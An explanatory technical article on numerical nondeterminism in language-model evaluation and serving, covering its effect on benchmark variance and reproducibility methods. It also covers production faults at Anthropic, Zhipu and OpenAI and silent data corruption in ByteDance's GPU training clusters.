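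Real independent runs vary less than this, because some problems are easy for the model and others are too hard. Yuan and colleagues also sampled answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a temperature of 0.7. When they averaged 16 runs in each of six configurations, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the number format. With 64 runs, it was 0.4 to 0.7 points. Multiplying by the square root of the number of runs gives roughly 3 to 7 points for a single run. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points for averages of 32 samples per AIME problem, which is equivalent to 4 to 7 points for one sample per problem.

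A single sampled run therefore has a standard deviation of around 5 points. For the greedy BF16 runs, the standard deviation was 5.44 on the A100 and 11.81 on the L40S, though each figure comes from only six runs. On this test, changing the hardware under greedy decoding changed the score at least as much as drawing a new set of random answers, so greedy decoding did not make a single score more precise. If two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 9 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 13, so a 10-point lead from one greedy run each is weak evidence that one model is better.

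The same formula explains much of the contrast with MATH500. The limit is 2.2 points for 500 problems, and it falls to 1.5 points for a model that solves about 87 percent of them, as this one does. The measured value was 1.04 points.

### Newer models and token probabilities

Later studies have found the same effect on other models and chips. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on four benchmarks and three types of GPU. In BF16, 31 to 100 percent of the answers differed between at least two of the GPU types. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on different numbers of GPUs, changing nothing else, and its AIME'24 accuracy varied by more than 4 percent. Smaller changes do not always affect the output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a single prompt run through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight gave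 a different answer, starting at token 58.

There is less evidence about larger models. In the server-load test described earlier, the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter model also diverged, but that test used school mathematics problems, which are much easier than AIME. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no large-scale experiments on models well above 70 billion parameters.

Some apparent nondeterminism comes from changes in the prompt. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 includes the current date, so Cooper and colleagues' runs on different days used slightly different prompts. This made up to 37.6 percent of answers differ in comparisons that otherwise showed no differences. Even the mathematical function can give different answers to different prompts. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date before taking their measurements.

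Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, studied token probabilities. They ran ten exam questions 50 times each in BF16 on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, filling the rest of the batch with other random questions. Rounding changed tokens' scores by similar amounts whatever their probability, but it changed the probabilities much more between about 0.1 and 0.9 than near 0 or 1. This follows from the formula that converts scores into probabilities, in which a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. If δ is 0.125, a probability of 50 percent changes by about 3 percentage points and a probability of 99 percent by about 0.1.

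The disturbance was about the same size on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' benchmark scores vary more because those models write longer answers or have more tokens with mid-range probabilities. They suggest that the token probabilities from one run may be enough to estimate a model's sensitivity. Cooper and colleagues' near-tie calculation gives this idea some support.

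Fu and colleagues saw probabilities vary more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw them vary less. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies tested different changes. Fu and colleagues used one GPU and changed the other prompts in the batch, and Yuan and colleagues compared GPU types and counts with the batch size held fixed. Evaluators can't infer a generally safe batch size from either result.

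### More precision, or a fixed order

Yuan and colleagues advise anyone who reports a single greedy run to use FP32. FP32 doubles the memory and running time compared with BF16, so they also built LayerCast, which needed 34 percent less memory than full FP32. LayerCast stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the chip uses them, so all the arithmetic is in FP32. On AIME'24 it also gave 13 correct answers in all six A100 configurations.

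Neither method fixes the order of the additions. Higher precision makes the differences smaller, so fewer near-ties flip, but not zero. In FP32, the two reasoning models still gave different texts across the twelve configurations on 24 and 30 percent of the hardest programming tasks. Cooper and colleagues found that LayerCast reduced divergence between GPU types to at most 0.51 percent of problems. Since the share of near-ties is proportional to the size of the lead, each tenfold increase in precision leaves about a tenth as many flips.

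Raising the precision of only part of a model can reduce agreement between runs. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 runs of the same models on the same hardware and found that 49 to 100 percent of the answers differed. They then recomputed the final step, in which the model scores its vocabulary, in FP32 whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points in the models it helped. When they extended the FP32 calculation to earlier layers, agreement fell from 63 to 44 percent. The original correction also stopped helping in batches of eight or more.

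Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions. It avoids tensor cores, whose arithmetic differs between GPU generations, and uses ordinary FP32 instructions, whose results the IEEE standard specifies exactly. It groups each sum according to the matrix dimensions alone. Its matrix multiplications gave bitwise identical results on the A100, L40S and H100 in every case they tested, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Attention still used ordinary kernels, so one token out of 381,426 on a set of school mathematics problems differed on the H100, without changing the final answer.

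In ReproFuse, the differences in matrix multiplication between three types of GPU disappear when the chips perform the same specified additions in the same order. A detailed enough design description can therefore predict how the output changes with the type of GPU, and the physical stance isn't needed even though the chips are physically different. The description does have to include the chip's arithmetic, which NVIDIA does not document for its tensor cores.

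### Repeated runs and what to report

An evaluator can also accept the variation and average over it. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a non-zero temperature, running the test several times, and reporting the mean accuracy, the average answer length and error bars. The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation is 1.25 points for an average of 16 runs and about 0.6 for an average of 64.

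A handful of runs is too few for a reliable average on a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that averages of five runs remained volatile, even on MATH500. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME may differ, and recommends reporting standard deviations and statistical tests.

Error bars from repeated runs also don't measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three greedy runs but states that these are not confidence intervals for the scores. The choice of questions is a larger source of uncertainty than the variation between runs.

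Suppose a model solves 54 percent of AIME problems on average, and the 30 problems in the benchmark are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error of a single run's score, as an estimate of performance on the whole pool, is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 30), or 9.1 points. If variation between runs contributes 5 points, the choice of problems contributes √(9.1² − 5²), or about 7.6 points. An evaluator could reduce that part only by adding problems, not by repeating runs.

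For others to check a score, a report needs to state the GPU type and count, batch size, number format, software versions, decoding settings and number of runs. *A Sober Look* found different MATH500 scores on different computing clusters even with the same model, random seeds and decoding settings. Publishing the result for each question also helps, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the total. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between BF16 and FP16, 19 percent of its answers to school mathematics problems changed between right and wrong.

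### Testing through an API

Many evaluators can reach a model only through an API, an interface for sending prompts to the provider's servers. They can choose the prompt and usually the temperature, but the provider chooses the chips, kernels, number format and batches. Some providers also let users set a random seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the randomness of sampling, but that removing numerical variation requires deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving. Only the provider can supply those. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI offers a seed and a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes to its systems, but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

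An API user can still repeat each question many times, spread the runs over different hours so that the server load varies, and save every answer with its date and model version. This gives a fair estimate of average performance under the provider's normal conditions, but it cannot separate numerical variation from sampling. The user also cannot tell from a single changed answer whether the provider updated the model or the request landed in a different batch.

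### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues think that making outputs identical is the wrong goal for most purposes. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, they argue, so a single fixed answer cannot show that the model solves a problem six times in ten or occasionally produces something harmful. They distinguish bitwise determinism, in which outputs are identical bit for bit, from distributional reproducibility, in which each kind of answer keeps appearing at the same rate, and semantic stability, in which the wording changes but the meaning does not. They would make the last two the normal goals and keep bitwise determinism for debugging, regression tests and certain kinds of training.

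Yuan and colleagues' results support part of this argument. In FP32, greedy decoding gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the same AIME'24 score, 43.3 percent, in all six A100 configurations. With random sampling at ordinary settings, the model averaged about 54 percent, so the reproducible greedy score was about 11 points below that average.

Joshi and colleagues support their first claim with a weaker experiment. They gave 17 models four tasks from GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests, along with reworded versions of the same questions. For each model, they divided the average accuracy on the reworded versions by the accuracy on the originals, once using a single greedy answer and once using a majority vote over ten sampled answers. The ratio was usually higher with the vote. For Claude, it was between 0.85 and 0.91 with the vote and between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding.

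The experiment compares one greedy answer with a vote among ten sampled answers, so it doesn't test whether nondeterministic computation helps. With fixed seeds and batch-invariant kernels, sampling would produce the same ten answers, and the same vote, on every run. The result gives some reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but it doesn't support preferring kernels whose results vary. The ratio is also an awkward measure, because a method can raise it by doing worse on the original questions. If a model replies with only the letter of its choice, the most common letter among many samples should be the one that greedy decoding picks, so the gap must come from longer replies, chance in the ten samples, or some other difference between the two procedures. The list of models also includes a "LLaMA-3 7B", a size that Meta did not release.

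Evaluators need to replay an answer exactly to find out why a model gave it, and they need many samples to estimate how often the model gives such answers. They can do both. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers randomly with a fixed seed and reproduced them across different numbers of GPUs.

Numerical variation would be a poor way to explore a model's possible answers. If two tokens have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, random sampling picks the second about three times in ten. Greedy decoding would pick it only if rounding shifted the difference between their scores by about 0.85, more than ten times the typical shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPUs.

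## The token-selection fault on Anthropic's servers in 2025

When one token is much more probable than the rest, rounding rarely stops a model from selecting it, but a fault in the software that selects tokens can. Some of the servers running Anthropic's Claude language models had such a fault in August and September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, traces the fault to a compiler and describes two others that overlapped with it.

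### Top-p sampling and top-k selection

Many tokens in a model's vocabulary make no sense in a given context. Each has a tiny probability, but if their probabilities add up to 1 percent, random sampling will put about ten of them into a 1,000-token answer. Top-p sampling prevents this by ranking the tokens by probability, keeping the most probable until their probabilities add up to a threshold *p*, and sampling only from those. Anthropic typically sets the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999.

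Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90, 6 and 3 percent, and all the others share the remaining 1 percent. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps only those three and rescales their probabilities to 90.9, 6.1 and 3.0 percent.

Ranking is slow because Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more, so the probabilities are spread across different chips. A top-k operation saves time by finding only the *k* largest values. An approximate version can be faster still, for example by dividing the list into groups, keeping the largest value in each group and ranking only those. This method always keeps the most probable token, but it can miss others that share a group with a more probable one. Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation on Google's TPU chips, believing that its errors would affect only the least probable candidates.

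In the example, losing the 3 percent token affects about 3 draws in 100. Losing the 90 percent token affects about 91 in 100, and the software then chooses between two tokens that it should rarely pick. With greedy decoding, the choice changes only if the top token is lost, and then it always changes.

### The workaround and the rewrite

In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and its engineers added a workaround for that case. They later traced the problem to mixed precision. A code change in August 2025 included a short program that reproduced the problem.

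Claude models compute token probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into TPU instructions, can speed up a program by converting some operations to FP32. A compiler setting called `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this and is on by default. As a result, some steps of token selection ran in FP32 and others in BF16.

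As a simplified example of how the steps could disagree, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 35.00 and 35.05 percent. Neighboring BF16 numbers in that range are about 0.2 percentage points apart, so both probabilities round to 34.96. A step in BF16 treats them as tied and may pick the first token, while a step in FP32 picks the second. Anthropic's code relied on such steps agreeing, and when they disagreed, it sometimes excluded the most probable token.

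The conversions made individual steps more precise, but the fault arose because the compiler converted only some of the steps. Du and colleagues saw a related effect: agreement between runs fell when they extended FP32 arithmetic to more of a model's layers. The compiler was working as intended, and Anthropic calls the result "expected behavior" of the setting. Monniaux had warned about this kind of compiler choice in 2007. An engineer could have found which steps ran at which precision from the compiled code, but not from the source code alone.

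On August 26, 2025 (August 25 elsewhere in the postmortem), Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the precision problem and improved the handling of tokens near the top-p threshold. The engineers removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token.

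Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same fault. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic does not say how many requests the fault affected.

### Diagnosing the compiler fault

The fault was hard to study because it changed with details that should not have mattered, such as which operations ran before or after the top-k step and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but compiler optimization is a plausible explanation. An optimizing compiler translates a long stretch of code at once and may merge neighboring operations. Adding a debugging instruction can therefore change the machine code around it, so an engineer may end up testing a different program from the one that failed.

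The same prompt could also work on one request and fail on the next. This was likely because batch size varies with server load, and the fault appeared only at certain batch sizes.

Anthropic's engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a short program and sent it to the XLA team at Google that had developed the approximate algorithm. The program gave correct results on CPUs, which suggested that the source code was sound and that the error arose either when the code was compiled for TPUs or in the chips themselves. A defective chip probably wasn't the cause, because the errors depended on the batch size and the surrounding code.

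Predicting this fault would have required knowing the compiled code and the batch size, but not the condition of a particular chip. The mathematical function and the source code would not have been enough, because the function gives the right probabilities and the source code, as written, keeps the most probable token. In practice, the engineers found the fault by working backwards from bad answers rather than by predicting it from the compiled code.

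Deterministic serving would not have fixed the fault. If a server always used a batch size that triggered it, the server would presumably drop the same token every time. Running the same program twice on the same TPU would then give identical results. The CPU comparison was more informative because the CPU ran different machine code.

### Misrouted requests and stray Thai characters

Two other faults were active at about the same time:

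| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed September 4, complete on all platforms September 18 |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | August 25 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 28 for the Opus models, September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Approximate top-k | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

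The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming one-million-token context window (the longest text a model can handle at once). At first it misrouted 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the share never exceeded 0.18 percent.

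About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One user could therefore get a long run of poor answers while another noticed nothing.

Predicting which requests would be affected would require knowing the routing rules and how each group of servers was configured. Knowing the order of additions or the compiled code would not help. Predicting the actual words would require more information, because Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

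The misconfigured TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors. This fault made the probabilities themselves wrong, whereas in the top-k fault the selection software could lose the most probable token even when the probabilities were right.

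Anthropic attributes the stray characters to a performance optimization and stopped them by reversing the change. Someone with a sufficiently detailed description of the software should therefore have been able to predict them. Anthropic doesn't say what the optimization did, so it is unclear whether the error would have been visible in the program or only in the machine code. Someone taking the intentional stance would not have predicted the characters, since a competent writer of English has no reason to insert a Thai greeting.

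Anthropic also states that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But the top-k fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, which tend to follow load, so the quality of some answers may still have varied with load by accident.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases them to a small group of servers or users first. These checks missed the degradation. The first user complaints, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback. Complaints that a model has become worse are common and hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, while OpenAI denied making significant changes.

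Benchmarks can miss this kind of fault partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If one wrong token appears in a calculation, the model may correct itself a few words later and still reach the right answer, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer records no error. In the load experiment by Xin and colleagues, ordinary rounding differences similarly changed the text of many answers but few of the final numbers.

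Small samples make a rare fault even harder to detect. Suppose a model normally solves 87 percent of the problems in a test, and a fault makes it fail on 0.8 percent of them, the initial share of misrouted requests. Its expected score falls by only 0.7 points. On a test of 500 problems, such as MATH500, the standard error of one score is about 1.5 points. The test would need more than 9,000 problems for the drop to be twice the standard error, and more still if some of the affected answers were correct. Meanwhile, the same fault would produce many bad answers on a service with millions of users.

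At 16 percent, the drop could have reached 14 points. An evaluation would have easily caught a drop that size, but only if its requests had gone through the live routing system while the fault was severe. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

The faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which added to the confusion. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the faulty answers.

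### Repairs and criticism

Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k operation with an exact one after its engineers found, during the investigation, that the exact version was no longer as slow as it had been. They also moved more operations to FP32 and worked with the XLA team on the compiler fault. The exact version can keep a slightly different set of tokens near the top-p threshold, and Anthropic warns that a few users may need to adjust their settings. Anthropic also began testing for unexpected characters before each release to catch faults like the one that produced the Thai greeting.

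Some outside engineers thought Anthropic relied too much on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who noted an "apparent absence of unit tests". Unit tests check one piece of code against known answers. The published test for the compiler fault only printed its results, so a person had to notice that they were wrong.

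A unit test would have been much more sensitive than a benchmark, because it could check directly whether the most probable token was on the list. But the fault depended on the batch size, the model configuration and the neighboring operations, so a test of the top-k operation alone could have passed while the full program failed. To catch the fault, a test would have had to run on TPUs with the same configuration and neighboring operations as the live servers, and across the batch sizes they used.

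Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, also quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether that flexibility was worth the effect on development speed and customers. Using more kinds of hardware means checking more compilers, but the routing fault did not depend on an unusual chip or compiler.

### Later investigations

Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* on April 23, 2026, in response to a second set of complaints. It describes three separate changes to the products built around the model. The servers that run the model were working normally.

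Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It had also added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail, which made the model worse at programming. The third cause was a bug in a feature that should have deleted old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.

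These changes affected what the model received, so someone who knew the actual input and settings could predict their effects from the mathematical function alone. The intentional stance also predicts the effects of the deletion bug fairly well, because people who lose their notes tend to forget why they made earlier decisions. The source code was also enough to find this bug. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code change and the related code, it found the bug, though the older Opus 4.6 did not.

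The deletion bug had nevertheless passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole system. Two unrelated experiments had made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the word limit, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3 percent drop. Better unit tests alone would therefore not have prevented all the failures of 2025.

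The Chinese developer Zhipu AI found a fault closer to the hardware in April 2026, when users of its GLM-5 models reported garbled text and repetition in long programming tasks. According to the news summary *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the engineers could not reproduce the problem under normal conditions, but it appeared in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests when they simulated heavy traffic.

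The main cause was a conflict over the cache of keys and values. Zhipu used one group of servers to process prompts and another to write answers. If a request ended early, the second group could give that request's cache space to a new request before the first group had finished writing to it. The late data then overwrote the new request's cache. A second bug let the software read cached data before the data had finished loading. Zhipu made the software wait for confirmation in both cases.

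An engineer could predict from the program that such a conflict was possible. To predict which answer it would spoil, they would need to know when each network transfer finished, to within a fraction of a second. As with atomic adds, working hardware produces different results depending on timing, but here the result is a corrupted cache rather than a different last digit.

Zhipu also found a way to detect bad answers without reading them. In speculative decoding, a fast method proposes several tokens at a time, and the main model accepts or rejects them. Very low acceptance indicated garbled text, and very high acceptance indicated repetition. Zhipu's servers now stop an answer if the accepted stretches average fewer than 1.4 tokens after the first 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96 percent.

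OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, in October 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) report that they found no single large cause. One small cause made answers switch from English to another language mid-sentence, almost the same symptom that Anthropic's misconfigured servers produced. It was a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and it affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The bug produced sequences unlike those the model had learned from. If the model processed those sequences correctly, one could have predicted the switch from its mathematical function and the exact tokens.

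The investigation missed another fault, which had been present since October 1. John Zachary Fitch, a Codex user, reported it in January 2026. The fault changed the settings of commands that Codex ran on some users' computers. It gave no obvious error message and appeared only in the release versions of the software.

Tibo and the Codex team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware in use. Some of the older hardware performed slightly worse, and they removed it from service. They don't say whether the cause was rounding, the software for those chips or defective parts.

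## Defective GPUs in ByteDance's training clusters

The faults at Anthropic and Zhipu arose in software, and the chips probably carried out their instructions correctly. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has found GPUs that carry out instructions incorrectly. Its engineers and their university colleagues described them in two papers at OSDI, a computer systems conference, in July 2026. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from the company's training clusters. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a system the researchers built to check calculations while a model is training. Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS detected 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs.

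### Wrong results without an error signal

Engineers call this kind of fault, in which hardware produces a wrong result without any error signal, silent data corruption (SDC). Zheng and colleagues distinguish it from two other failures. In a crash, the program stops abnormally, for example because of an illegal instruction. In a detected unrecoverable error, the hardware or software detects the error and stops the program before the error can spread. Both alert the engineers immediately, whereas after silent data corruption the program keeps running with the wrong result.

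GPU memory uses an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few check bits with each group of data bits. When the chip reads the data back, it recalculates the check bits, and a mismatch shows that a bit has changed. Common codes can repair one flipped bit and detect two. But ECC only checks that the number read from memory is the one that was stored. If a defective adder computes 1230 + 4 and gets 5330, the memory stores 5330 with matching check bits, and every later ECC check passes.

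Silent data corruption can cause a crash later. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a third OSDI paper from ByteDance, describes a mixture-of-experts model in which one wrong bit sent a token to the wrong group of experts. About 30 operations later, the program stopped because two tables of numbers had different sizes. The error message pointed to code that was correct, and engineers spent 14 days finding the cause by hand.

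### Ten runs from one checkpoint

The loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. It normally falls slowly during training, so a sudden spike suggests that something is wrong. After a spike in one ByteDance job, the engineers restarted training from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state, and eventually had ten runs from it. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2 but not in runs 3 and 4. It spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at completely different steps from the first two.

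An ordinary bug in the training code would usually cause trouble at the same point in each run, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. They stopped the job, took the suspected machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective. The ten runs alone could not have proved that the hardware was at fault, because a software bug that depends on timing can also appear in some runs and not others, and without deterministic training even fault-free runs differ in their rounding.

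Of the 23 GPUs in the study, 13 were found because they interrupted training jobs. The other 10 failed offline tests that used real training workloads. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers usually suspect software first and can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that does not exist.

### Age and electrical stress

ByteDance detected 25 percent of its confirmed cases in tests before deployment, another 25 percent within the first two months of service, 10 percent within six months and 40 percent around a year after deployment. Once a GPU starts making errors, its error rate usually rises.

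The vendor's analysis suggests that long periods of heavy computation put electrical stress on the circuits and gradually change their resistance. This could cause errors, for example by slowing a signal so that the next part of the circuit reads it before it has settled. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the underlying cause is wear rather than manufacturing defects.

The rising error rates support this better than the dates do, because a GPU with a very rare fault could have had it from the start without anyone noticing for a year. Wear in service can't explain the quarter of cases that ByteDance found before deployment, so manufacturing defects probably account for some of them.

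The faults also persisted. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it had occurred, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. A diagnostic tool had reported a memory fault on one of these GPUs, but after a reboot the GPU passed every offline test. A month later, AEGIS detected more errors on it, and the tool reported the same memory fault. A cosmic ray, by contrast, can flip a bit in a healthy chip without permanently damaging it.

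### Kernels, number formats and input values

Most of the 23 GPUs failed on only some operations. Zheng and colleagues recorded the kernel in which each GPU's first error appeared. Their percentages correspond to four GPUs for matrix multiplication, four for a mixture-of-experts kernel, three for attention, and two for each of six other kernels, including RMSNorm.

The four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication all gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, but three failed in FP32 and three in the 64-bit format FP64. The suggested reason is that circuits for more precise arithmetic contain more transistors, so more can go wrong. Four GPUs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that switching from BF16 to FP32, which greatly reduces numerical variation, does not protect against defective hardware and would have introduced errors on three of them.

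Lei and colleagues also found a GPU with a fault in the circuits that multiply BF16 matrices. The wrong numbers formed a regular pattern in the output, often four in a row. The researchers recorded which part of the chip had computed each wrong number and traced the errors to one execution unit, number 94. The errors occurred only when that unit ran a matrix instruction. Its ordinary arithmetic circuits gave correct results for the same inputs.

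Whether a defective GPU makes errors can also depend on the input values. In another test, Zheng and colleagues multiplied FP32 matrices with values of different magnitudes on three defective GPUs. Two of the GPUs made errors across the whole range, while the third did so only within certain bands of values. The third GPU's errors were below 0.001, small enough for later calculations to absorb easily.

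None of these faults left a trace in the usual monitoring data. The number of ECC errors was unrelated to the number of wrong results. Clock speeds, temperature limits, performance counters and status registers looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones. The physical state of the circuit determined the errors, but none of the available readings described that state. Testing can show engineers which unit fails on which instruction, but not when the next error will occur.

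Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of their cases because ECC protects it, but Lei and colleagues report a GPU on which a stored number came back with one bit changed and no ECC alarm. They attribute this to the memory and suspect that ECC failed. The two papers may describe different devices, but the second case shows that ECC protection isn't enough to rule out memory.

### A matrix product that should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰

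In one incident, Lei and colleagues traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and ran the same kernel on the same GPU about 920,000 times. One number in the result should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU occasionally produced one of three wrong values instead: a number close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity.

A single flipped bit can cause an error this large. In FP32 and BF16, flipping the sign bit turns a negative number into a positive one. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent would divide this number by 2¹²⁸, leaving about −2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Lei and colleagues do not say which bits changed. Infinity would have required more than one flipped bit in the final result, or an error earlier in the calculation.

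They estimate the error rate at 2 × 10⁻⁹ but do not state what it is a rate of. It is most likely the share of individual output numbers that were wrong, since each kernel run produces a whole matrix of them. For a matrix of 768 by 2,048, the output size in the case of execution unit 94, that would mean about 0.003 wrong numbers per run, or about one run in 320 containing an error if the errors occurred separately. The rate cannot be the share of runs that contained an error, because 920,000 runs would then produce an average of 0.002 errors, and they saw at least three.

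The fault also rarely showed up when running a whole program. Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small model, 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and the loss diverged only once. As in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the errors depended on the inputs. When Lei and colleagues multiplied the two input matrices by various constants, errors appeared only in certain ranges.

### Removing numerical variation first

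Engineers can show that a GPU is defective by running the same calculation on it and on a healthy GPU and comparing the results bit by bit. This works only if two healthy GPUs always produce identical results.

Training runs often do not add numbers in the same order each time. Some kernels use atomic adds, which combine numbers in a varying order. Large jobs also train many copies of the model on different parts of the data and regularly add together the changes each copy calculates. The software that does this over the network may change the order of the additions when a network card fails or slows down. Moving a job to a smaller cluster for testing can also change the kernels and how the additions are grouped.

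Zheng and colleagues measured the last of these effects by running a training job on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs including a defective one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs changed the loss more than the defective GPU did. Someone who compared only the loss curves could have mistaken the healthy 128-GPU run for the corrupted one.

ByteDance therefore makes the whole training job deterministic. Engineers fix the random seeds, the choice of kernels, the order of additions and the way GPUs combine their results over the network. The job still shuffles its data randomly, but a repeated run uses the same shuffle. These settings stay on during normal training so that a replay performs exactly the same arithmetic as the original run.

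The time per training step changed by less than 0.01 percent, and debugging time fell by 70 percent. Deterministic serving has much higher overhead, probably because batch size keeps changing during serving but can stay fixed during training.

Software bugs can still cause differences between runs after training has been made deterministic, although Zheng and colleagues write that any remaining difference must come from a hardware fault. Zhou and colleagues found a mismatch caused by a seven-year-old race condition in a PyTorch kernel, where the result depended on which thread finished first. AEGIS also raised an alarm over a software bug that made a kernel write outside its own memory. Engineers therefore still have to run the same program on other devices to check whether the error occurs on only one.

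### Diagnosis by replay

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that required only two replays. It divides the machines into groups in two different ways and finds the machine that is in the failing group both times. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first replay uses groups of four neighbors, and the group 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. The second groups the machines by their remainder after division by 6, and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, which leaves machine 13 as the only one in both failing groups.

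However, the method works only if the fault appears in both replays. If it appears in one replay in ten, a single attempt succeeds about one time in a hundred. Zheng and colleagues estimate that for a fault visible in 0.01 percent of runs, the method would use almost as much computing as training three full models.

Their own system, SDCHunter, looks for the first wrong bits instead of waiting for a visible failure. In a large training job, each copy of the model is itself spread over many GPUs, which handle successive groups of layers called pipeline stages. The diagnosis goes as follows:

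1. When the loss spikes or the program stops unexpectedly, SDCHunter reloads a recent checkpoint with the same model, data and settings.
2. It divides the copies of the model into two halves and gives both halves the same data. On healthy hardware, each copy should now match its partner in the other half exactly.
3. Wherever one pipeline stage passes numbers to the next, it computes a hash, a short number calculated from all the values. If any value changes, the hash almost certainly changes too.
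4. It compares the partners' hashes. If they differ, a third copy on spare machines shows which one is wrong.
5. The engineers remove that group of machines, and training resumes from the last checkpoint known to be good.
6. Away from the main job, SDCHunter repeats the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy group. It now hashes every intermediate result, and the first mismatch identifies the kernel and the GPU.
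7. It replays the calculation on that GPU many times to confirm that the error recurs.

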